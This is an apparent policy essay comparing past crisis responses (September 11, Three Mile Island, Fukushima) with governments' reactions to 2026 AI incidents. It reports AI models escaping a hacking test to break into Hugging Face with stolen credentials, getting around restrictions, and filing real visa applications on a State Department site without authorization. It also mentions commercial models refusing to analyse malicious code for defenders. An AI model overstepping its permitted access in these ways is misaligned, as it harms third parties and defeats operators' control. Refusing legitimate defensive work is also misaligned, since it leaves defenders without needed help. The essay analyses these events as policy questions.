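In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers to investigate terrorism. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it.

By then, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. According to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the agency relied on presidential orders from late 2001 until a secret court approved the program under Section 215 in May 2006. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. If one of 22 designated officials had reasonable suspicion that a number was connected with terrorism, analysts could look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further.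 If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, a single suspect number could lead to about a million phones.

The public learned of the program only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave classified documents to journalists. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the independent federal agency that then investigated the program. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) concluded that the law did not authorize the program. Section 215 covered records relevant to a particular FBI investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's phone records every day. The Board could not identify "a single instance" in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. It recommended ending the program, though two of its five members disagreed. Congress ended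 the bulk collection in 2015.

The program lasted so long because it was secret, not because officials were corrupt. The Board found no sign of bad faith. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators reconsider an emergency power, but it works poorly when the public and many legislators don't know how the government is using that power. Until August 2013, no court had published a full explanation of why the program was legal. The Oversight Board, which the official inquiry into the attacks had recommended in 2004, had no members from January 2008 to August 2012.

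As far as anyone knows, the program did not make terrorism more likely. Secret emergency powers over AI could be more dangerous if they gave a few officials control of the most capable models.

### From al-Qaeda to Iraq

The invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 targeted the group responsible for the attacks, al-Qaeda, which the Taliban government was sheltering. Iraq had played no part in the attacks. But some American officials had wanted to remove its dictator, Saddam Hussein, for years, and a 1998 law had made his removal official policy. On the afternoon of September 11, an aide noted that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to know whether the evidence was good enough to hit Saddam at the same time. In November, President George W. Bush told Rumsfeld to update the plan for a war with Iraq.

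The Bush administration argued that September 11 had changed how much risk the country could accept. It said that Iraq might give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to terrorists, and that the United States could be attacked if it waited for proof. Congress authorized the war in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons. The official inquiry into September 11 found no evidence that Iraq had helped to carry out the attacks. In a poll in September 2003, about seven in ten Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein was personally involved.

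The invasion of Iraq was arguably the most counterproductive response to September 11. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. In 2006, American intelligence agencies judged that the war was attracting new supporters to the jihadist movement. An al-Qaeda branch that grew up fighting the occupation later became the Islamic State, which organized or inspired attacks in Europe and the United States. Defenders of the war reply that Saddam had used chemical weapons before and might have rebuilt his programs, and that Libya gave up its own weapons programs in December 2003. But Libya had already been negotiating over its isolation for years, and the possible future danger from Iraq has to be weighed against the actual growth of the jihadist movement.

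Some officials wanted this war before the attacks, and the attacks made Congress and the public willing to accept it. Similarly, an official who already wanted a confrontation with China could use an American model's escape to justify one, even though the confrontation would do nothing to stop the next escape.

### The anthrax letters

A week after the hijackings, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations, and later to two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters are the closest thing in this history to an AI warning shot, because they killed few people but suggested that one person with the right training could do enormous harm with a dangerous technology.

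Many people first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq of sending the anthrax letters. In February 2003, while arguing for action against Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations Security Council that less than a teaspoon of anthrax had shut down the US Senate. But the FBI eventually traced the spores to an American army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had acted alone in sending the letters.

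Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier pursued a different scientist, who won a multimillion-dollar settlement. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. The FBI answered that it had also relied on ordinary detective work, including records of Ivins working alone in the laboratory at night.

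By the time the FBI named Ivins, the government had spent years building more laboratories like his. Federal spending on civilian biodefense had grown from several hundred million dollars in 2001 to several billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 415 registered laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. Nearly 15,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

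Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that this growth increased the chance of an accident or a theft. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each worker has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of stealing and releasing a pathogen. The chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 2% with 2,000 workers and about 14% with 15,000. In one accident, in 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, and the university failed to report it. In 2015, the Pentagon discovered that an army facility in Utah had for years been sending nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead. The Government Accountability Office had warned in 2007 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all these laboratories or judging their combined risk.

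Supporters of the expansion reply that it left the country better prepared. The government stockpiled antibiotics and vaccines, and a smallpox vaccine developed with biodefense money protected people against mpox in 2022. Congress also required background checks for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. In the invented example, if insiders were the only danger, better preparation would have to cut the harm from each release to one-seventh to offset the risk from the extra workers. The reduction needed in practice is smaller, because vaccines and trained staff also help against foreign attacks and natural outbreaks.

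Nobody has measured either side of this comparison well. No known release from the new laboratories has caused an epidemic, but one bad release could outweigh decades of benefits. The expansion therefore plausibly raised the risk of catastrophe, though this is not proven. The FBI also suggested that Ivins had wanted to rescue his failing vaccine program by frightening the government, in which case the response gave him what he wanted.

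AI defense could create the same problem. To find weaknesses before criminals do, a government might pay dozens of teams to build models that are good at hacking or designing pathogens. Each team would be another place from which such a model could escape or be stolen. Unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos after Anthropic shared it with other organizations to help them repair their software. This doesn't mean that sharing it was a mistake, but it is a reason to weigh the added risk of giving more people access.

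### Locked doors and alert passengers

Some responses to September 11 worked well and cost little. The hijackers had been able to enter the cockpits, so regulators required airlines to fit stronger doors that pilots could lock. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while American regulators usually accept up to $1–10 million. They used the same method to estimate that armed air marshals cost $180 million per life saved. Their later model, summarized by Ohio State University's Mershon Center, found that the marshals cost over $1 billion a year and reduced the risk of an attack by only 0.2%. Both estimates rely on the researchers' judgments about how often each measure would stop a hijacker, but the gap between the doors and the marshals is so wide that moderate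 errors would not close it.

Passengers also became more willing to resist. Before 2001, most hijackings had ended in negotiations, so crews and passengers had good reason to stay calm and cooperate. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back. Passengers and crew stopped a man with a bomb in his shoe later in 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism official in New York, thought most of the important work since the attacks had relied on police and intelligence capacity that already existed, and that the huge budget increases had added little.

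The cockpit doors worked because they fixed a specific weakness that the attack had revealed. The AI equivalent might be to physically disconnect hacking tests from the internet, so that an error in the test setup could not connect a model to real companies. But even a good fix can fail in a new way. In 2015, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings used the cockpit door to lock out his captain and everyone else who could have stopped him, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

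### How far the comparison goes

Al-Qaeda could plan around new defenses and wanted its victims to overreact. Osama bin Laden said he hoped to bankrupt the United States. A model that breaks into a company while trying to pass a test is not trying to influence how governments respond, so a well-designed repair may work. That would change if a more capable AI deliberately worked against its operators, because it could look for ways around their defenses as a terrorist would.

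September 11 was also a completed attack that people around the world watched on television, while the AI break-ins of 2026 killed nobody. A milder shock is less likely to lead to a war, but also less likely to lead to useful safety measures, such as new cockpit doors on every plane. The size of the reaction depends on leaders as well as the event. Mueller and Stewart argue that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism, so politicians may have more choice than they think.

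In 2001, the American government already had agencies to expand and plans to carry out. The NSA could collect more records, the Pentagon could update a war plan, and the aviation regulator could order new cockpit doors. No American regulator has comparable authority over AI models. After an AI disaster, the military and intelligence services would probably be the most prepared to act.

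## How does regulation end up aimed at the wrong risk?

The agencies most prepared to act after a disaster may be prepared for a different danger. They can then write a clear rule and enforce it fairly, yet leave the main problem unchanged. Usually, people first define the problem by the latest event and blame whoever is most visible. Officials then use the powers and draft laws they already have, and their rule moves some of the risk elsewhere.

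### Love Canal

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit spreads through a society in an "availability cascade". Public talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. Some people join in because they assume that others know more than they do. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they would lose friends or votes by disagreeing.

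Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and a playground replaced the canal, and more than 200 houses went up around them. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several years of heavy rain. By 1978, the local newspaper was printing frightening stories and a resident named Lois Gibbs was organizing her neighbors. Studies that reached Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illnesses. Anyone who questioned the studies risked being called part of a cover-up until other researchers discredited the findings two years later.

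Most of the blame fell on Hooker, whose parent company eventually paid $98 million to New York State and $129 million to the federal government. The local officials who had allowed a school and houses on the site were a less obvious target.

The Environmental Protection Agency had started drafting a law on abandoned waste dumps before the Love Canal story broke. The story gave the draft the publicity it needed, and Congress passed it in 1980 as the Superfund law. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents, and they argue that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money.

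A less reassuring state study, published in 2011, found more premature births than expected among babies born in the neighborhood before the evacuation. The comparison with diet also assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent the money on something better, but without Love Canal it might have spent nothing on either problem. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a danger that governments have neglected for years.

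### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident showed regulators that they had been watching for the wrong kind of accident. That was more useful than the public pressure emphasized by the security experts who spoke of a "Three Mile Island for AI". They thought only a real accident would create enough pressure to make politicians act.

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at one of Three Mile Island's reactors stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

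President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October that the operators had made serious mistakes, but that they had poor training, confusing instructions and a badly designed control room. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, an accident so fast that only automatic equipment could respond. It had paid much less attention to small leaks, which were more likely and depended on what the operators did. Kemeny's commission found that the radiation had done little or no physical harm, and that the main health effect was mental stress.

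Regulators then required better training, realistic simulators and clearer control rooms. In December 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American plant, compares it with the others and gives the results privately to the company's chief executive. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident at one badly run plant could have turned the public against all of them. A regulator with the power to close plants also backed the institute. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the century, though nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the institute and how much to the new federal rules.

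lc, in the post that made the hopeful case for warning shots, credited Three Mile Island with ending the construction of new American plants. The timing does not quite fit. Orders for reactors peaked in 1973 and had almost stopped by 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates were high and reactors were costing far more than planned. Companies later canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. On the other hand, the plants under construction in 1979 faced expensive redesigns and long delays, which discouraged anyone from ordering more. The accident therefore probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun. That makes it weak evidence that a disaster would stop AI development, because investment in AI is growing quickly.

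### Closing reactors after Fukushima

A risk trade-off occurs when a measure that reduces one risk increases another. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates a hazard of its own, so a rule of always choosing the cautious option gives no guidance. Economists have since measured such a trade-off after a nuclear accident.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Nuclear reactors had supplied over 30% of the country's electricity, but within 14 months they supplied none. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose.

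*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studied how higher electricity prices affected people in Japan's 21 largest cities. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on reactors, but only 15% in Chugoku, which had barely used them. The government approved price changes based on the companies' costs, so prices did not rise simply because people wanted more electricity. Households cut their use a month or two after a price rise, and cut it most in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electric heating. The study found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, and estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014.

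Neidell and colleagues conclude that closing the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident. They had found no death directly attributable to radiation, though one projection expected 130 in the long run, and a newspaper's survey of local governments put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232. Together these total 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities. But those cities hold only 28% of Japan's population, and if everyone else reacted the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600. The evacuation, like the closures, was a response to the accident. If some of it was unnecessary, part of those 1,232 deaths should be attributed to the response rather than the accident, which would strengthen the economists' conclusion.

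The Japanese government also ran campaigns asking people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill*, a study in the *American Economic Journal*, found that these campaigns significantly increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

Shortly before the Fukushima accident, Germany's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors, reversing an earlier government's plan to close them all by 2022. After the accident, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested. The government took eight older reactors offline and by May had returned to a version of the earlier plan. German reactors did not face tsunamis like Japan's, but Chancellor Angela Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

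In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) examined the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. Using hourly data on demand, weather, prices and power plants, they trained a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would produce with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The economists put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the cost of those deaths at $8.7 billion, which implies a value of about $8 million per life.

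Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of what Germany gained from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste fell far short of $12 billion. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, the health costs were lower in a later version with data up to 2019, at €3–8 billion a year. The lower range leaves less room for error, especially since accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their cost precisely.

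In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported closing the country's nuclear plants. Deschenes suggests that people remember the fear after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, while nobody can trace an individual death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

The German policy achieved its aim, because a closed reactor is less likely to melt down. But it moved risk from a rare accident to everyday pollution, which kills people but cannot cause a sudden national disaster. A rule on AI could move risk in the opposite direction. If developers had to wait months for permission to release a model, they might use it inside the company while they waited, perhaps with fewer safeguards. The delay would keep the model from criminals for longer, but it would also give the model more chances to escape from its developers.

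### When the answer is more AI

Whether governments restrict AI development after a warning shot depends on more than the damage it does. The event has to come early enough for governments to act. It has to surprise people, and they have to notice it as a single shock rather than get used to it over years. They then have to attribute it to AI and conclude that the world needs less AI, or at least slower progress. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready.

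If a terrorist used AI to design a pandemic, people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might carry no sign that its designer used a chatbot. An AI company might find the conversations in its records, but safeguards too weak to stop the terrorist might also have failed to mark those conversations as worth keeping. A careful attacker could also split the work among several accounts or use an open-weight model, which leaves no records with any company. Governments would want AI to help design vaccines and watch for new outbreaks, so the pandemic could easily speed up AI development.

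People could more easily attribute a cyberattack to AI. They would also notice one that interrupted daily life, as Americans did in 2021 when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems and the company stopped pumping fuel, leaving drivers in line for gasoline. But defenders can use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". If a hostile government were behind an attack, the public would probably be angrier at that government than at the company whose model the hackers had used.

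Anthropic sells the defense it recommends, but the recommendation may still be right. Giving defenders better AI is a sensible response if misuse is the main danger, but if the main danger is loss of control, putting more AI into important computer systems gives a model that ignores its operators more opportunities to do harm.

### The order of June 2

The American response to Mythos mostly followed this pattern. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen their computer defenses and to give hospitals, small banks and local utilities better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and repair software flaws. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial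 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the administration's goal as rapidly deploying "the best and safest tech" to defeat threats.

The order also creates a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order rules out requiring a license or permission, as did a nearly identical draft that the White House shelved in May.

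The choice of agencies shows how much the first event shaped the response. Mythos worried the banks, so the Treasury, which had done little on AI six months earlier, became one of the leading agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, says these agencies were chosen because frontier models were transforming cybersecurity in particular. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models for both cyber and biological dangers, but the order gives Commerce only a consulting role.

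The order suits the danger that Mythos revealed. Anthropic had chosen to warn software makers before releasing the model, and the order could help a less careful company do the same if it volunteered. The order would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened in July, before the agencies' August 1 deadline to design the voluntary system. Even a finished system would have measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, which OpenAI was already testing when the models escaped the test environment. Officials would also have needed to assess whether the models would pursue a goal outside the test and whether the environment could contain them.

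Another part of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could deter criminals, but nobody had instructed OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and the main federal hacking law generally covers people who act knowingly or intentionally.

Officials in June already had some evidence of the other danger, though it would be unfair to blame them for not foreseeing what happened in July. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists cases of AI models getting around their makers' restrictions among the reasons the administration changed its policy. That concern affected the order much less than Mythos did, although the national security memorandum signed a few days later asks agencies to work on keeping AI controllable.

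A better-aimed rule would apply to models before their developers release them. Peter Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it did not cover models used inside the companies that build them. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa wanted controls outside the model that would restrict it whatever its instructions. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for regular independent testing and compulsory disclosure of security incidents. Disclosure would not have stopped the first break-in, but it might have prevented later ones. If Google had noticed and reported its model's break-ins in May, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July.

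### Should governments restrict open models or promote them?

The Hugging Face intrusion also revived an older argument about open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial American models refused to examine the malicious code, because a request to study an attack looks much like a request to prepare one. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own servers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should therefore support open models that can compete with Chinese ones.

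Robert Trager expected governments to restrict open models. He said that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them," so a government that took strong models away from companies like Hugging Face might have to provide those companies with AI defenses, much as it provides police.

Neither promoting nor restricting open models would have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI's own closed models carried it out, with their refusals deliberately reduced for the test. Promoting open models would have made the investigation easier, while restricting them could have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used. This supports giving defenders access to capable models, but not necessarily giving everyone access. A commercial developer could approve trusted security teams in advance, turn off some refusals for them, and withdraw access if someone abused it, whereas nobody can recall an open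 model after people have downloaded it.

The main argument for restricting open models is that criminals and terrorists could misuse them, and it may be a good one. But a government that restricted open models because of the Hugging Face intrusion would punish developers who had nothing to do with it. The restrictions could also leave more of AI development to a few large companies, including the one whose test had failed.

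### Subpoenas and ballots

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the commission had reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that the commission was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It relied on that power because Congress had not passed a law about AI escaping from tests.

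The threat of an investigation might make companies more careful, though one opened after the July intrusion could not have stopped it. The commission can punish a company that promises its customers more safety than it delivers. It has also treated poor data security as an unfair practice for years, and has often required companies to accept 20 years of outside checks. An order like that could make an AI developer repair its test environments. But consumer law is poorly suited to this purpose, because the main victim in July was another company, and a research prototype has no customers to mislead.

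The subpoenas could also discourage honesty. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own test records, which no law required it to do. A developer that expects a subpoena after such a search may decide not to look. But investigators can also uncover incidents that a company has kept to itself. A rule that required every developer to search its records, and treated those that reported promptly more leniently, would still bring hidden incidents to light while giving developers less reason to avoid looking.

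On November 3, voters chose a more visible target, siding against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes were a reasonable response to those concerns. They would be a mistake only if politicians treated them as an answer to the break-ins, which OpenAI's models had carried out without any of the proposed data centers.

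The votes could still affect the risk of catastrophe. If enough towns refuse, a shortage of computing power might slow frontier model development and give safety researchers more time. If companies build in another state instead, the main effect is that different people live near the data center. If they move to a country with weaker oversight, the American government will find it harder to inspect their work.

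### What cyber rules can contribute

A rule aimed at misuse may still help with loss of control. Fixing a software flaw stops both criminals and escaped models that would have used it. OpenAI's models also used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, so companies need to protect their passwords and access keys too. The June order expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and officials who learn to test unreleased models for hacking ability could later test whether those models follow instructions. After 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly redirected its existing staff and legal authority toward operators and small leaks.

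The government has less to build on in AI. Horizon reports that the main civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon recruits for such jobs, so it has a reason to emphasize the shortage, but the losses are large. The NSA has more technical skill, but outside researchers cannot check a classified test or learn much from it. Hacking experts may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. Horizon expects that if the next shock came from biology, agencies that have handled biological incidents would have a larger role.

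Kahn and Forlini report that in July the White House was considering an industry body to set safety standards for frontier AI, modeled on the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar body, with voluntary membership at first. The nuclear companies' institute shows that such a body can work, but its members knew that a federal regulator could shut down their plants. Under the June order, an AI developer that ignored the new body's advice would face no comparable threat.

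## When is a response only for show?

A safety body whose advice companies can ignore may still reassure the public. If that is all it does, it is a cosmetic response. The people behind such measures often mean well, so examining a measure's effects is more useful than examining their motives.

### Symbols, fantasies and theater

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman tried to explain why Americans often stopped protesting against powerful companies once Congress passed a law, even if the law changed little. He argued that companies have lawyers who follow every ruling, and that these companies often get what they want from the agency in charge. Most voters never hear about the rulings. Once a law passes, they feel that someone is dealing with the problem and turn to other worries.

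In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage. These plans look like ordinary emergency plans but aren't based on experience with similar emergencies. During the Cold War, American officials planned to move about 150 million people out of likely target areas before a nuclear attack. In Alaska, the oil industry had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989 and spilled somewhat more than that, the barge that was supposed to carry the cleanup equipment was out of service, and it took more than twice as long to arrive as the plan allowed. The barge would not have helped much even if it had arrived on time, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a large spill at sea.

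Security expert Bruce Schneier popularized the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that reassure people more than they protect them. Critics apply it to airport screening, but Schneier later defended some of these measures. Strangers almost never steal babies from hospitals, but many parents fear it, and an inexpensive electronic bracelet on the baby's ankle calms them. Security theater is harmless, or even kind, when people are more frightened than they should be, but after an AI warning shot the public may not be frightened enough.

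"Safetywashing" means exaggerating progress on AI safety, much as some companies exaggerate how green they are. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined language models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single capability score, then compared it with their results on tests that researchers used to measure safety. Many safety scores, including those on well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose almost in step with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, do no safety work, and still report progress on safety. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous, so an improvement there would have been stronger evidence of progress on safety. The models in the study are now old, but it is still worth asking whether a more capable model would automatically do better on any new safety test.

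These ideas describe different failures. An AI law could contain sensible rules and still be symbolic in Edelman's sense if nobody enforced it. A fantasy document would fail even if everyone followed it exactly. Security theater has to be seen to work, so it tends to appear where the public is looking. Safetywashing requires only a misleading measurement, not a rule or plan.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a cosmetic response from a real one:

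1. Would the measure have prevented or limited the event? A sealed test environment would have stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face. A warning label on chatbots would not.
2. Does it bind anyone? Someone has to be able to punish a company that ignores it.
3. Can someone outside the company check whether it complies?
4. Does it cost the company anything? If it loses no money, time or freedom, it would probably have done the same thing anyway.

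The question about cost is the least reliable of the four. Stronger cockpit doors were cheap and worked well, while much of the expensive security spending after September 11 achieved little. A measure can also do well on all four questions and still be a bad idea, as a total ban on hacking tests would be.

A measure's details can determine whether it binds anyone. OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring the government to evaluate new models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would often miss it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supported the bill but noted that a company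 could afford the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, if the alternative was to stop selling its model. He thought a court order would matter more.

### How a gesture can do harm

A cosmetic response can reassure people who would otherwise have demanded something better. It can also use up political attention, because officials and legislators have limited time for meetings and debate. And it can help a company continue as before, since the company can answer critics by pointing to a pledge it signed.

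For example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a strong law would halve it. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the overall risk is 8.5%. If a public pledge satisfies enough voters to cut that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to 9.5%. To offset this increase, the pledge would have to lower the risk that remains if the law fails from 10% to below 8.9%, which would be a large effect for a pledge.

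The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if no strong law was coming anyway. That may be true of the United States in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. AI executives signed their voluntary accord with the White House about two weeks later, so the accord cannot have caused the delay, although it could prolong it.

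### The case for starting small

Weak measures sometimes lead to stronger ones. In October 1948, smog from a zinc works and a steel mill in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed twenty people and made thousands ill. Congress first responded in 1955, with a law that only funded research. It gave federal officials no power to make anyone pollute less, so it would have failed most of the tests above. But the research gave later campaigners better evidence, and federal health officials gained experience with the problem. California set its own limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, which showed that carmakers could meet them. In 1970, Congress passed a Clean Air Act that set national standards and ordered a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that federal clean air laws had prevented more than 100,000 early deaths in 1990.

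This history supports starting with modest measures, but only certain kinds. The 1955 law paid for people to keep studying the problem, and it left states free to go further. A pledge that creates no expertise would lack the first advantage, and a weak federal law that forbids stronger state laws would lack the second. The United States also took 22 years after Donora to pass the 1970 law. Smog killed people throughout that time, but it could not have prevented the country from trying again.

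### The measures of 2026

As of early December, none of the main American measures that followed the 2026 incidents passed all four tests. The table shows their results, with the Hugging Face intrusion as the event to prevent.

| Measure | Would it have helped in July? | Binding? | Outside checks? | Cost to developers? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force and its accord | Perhaps, if auditors inspected test environments | Not legally | Promised | Little so far | Too early to judge |
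| FRONTIER Act | Possibly | Yes, if it passes | Yes | Yes | Strong on paper, but not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as leaked | Probably not | Yes, if it passes | Weak | Some | Fails in this version |
| OpenAI's rewritten safety rules | Probably, if staff act on alerts | Weakly | Little | Some | Too early to judge |
| Companies' plans for containing a model | Possibly | No | Rarely | Little | Fails at most companies |
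| Embedded outside evaluators | Perhaps | No | Yes | Some | Passes on outside checks, fails on binding |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced a task force on AI. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its first stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, and it was also meant to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the wider membership includes the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury,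 and the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's responsibilities.

The task force soon had an incident to deal with. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident in October. The task force then told AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

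*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) called this demand a mandate, but no new law backs it. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these at least covers the danger that the break-ins revealed. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael took charge of building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The next day, three federal agencies published advice on handling incidents, which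 is also voluntary.

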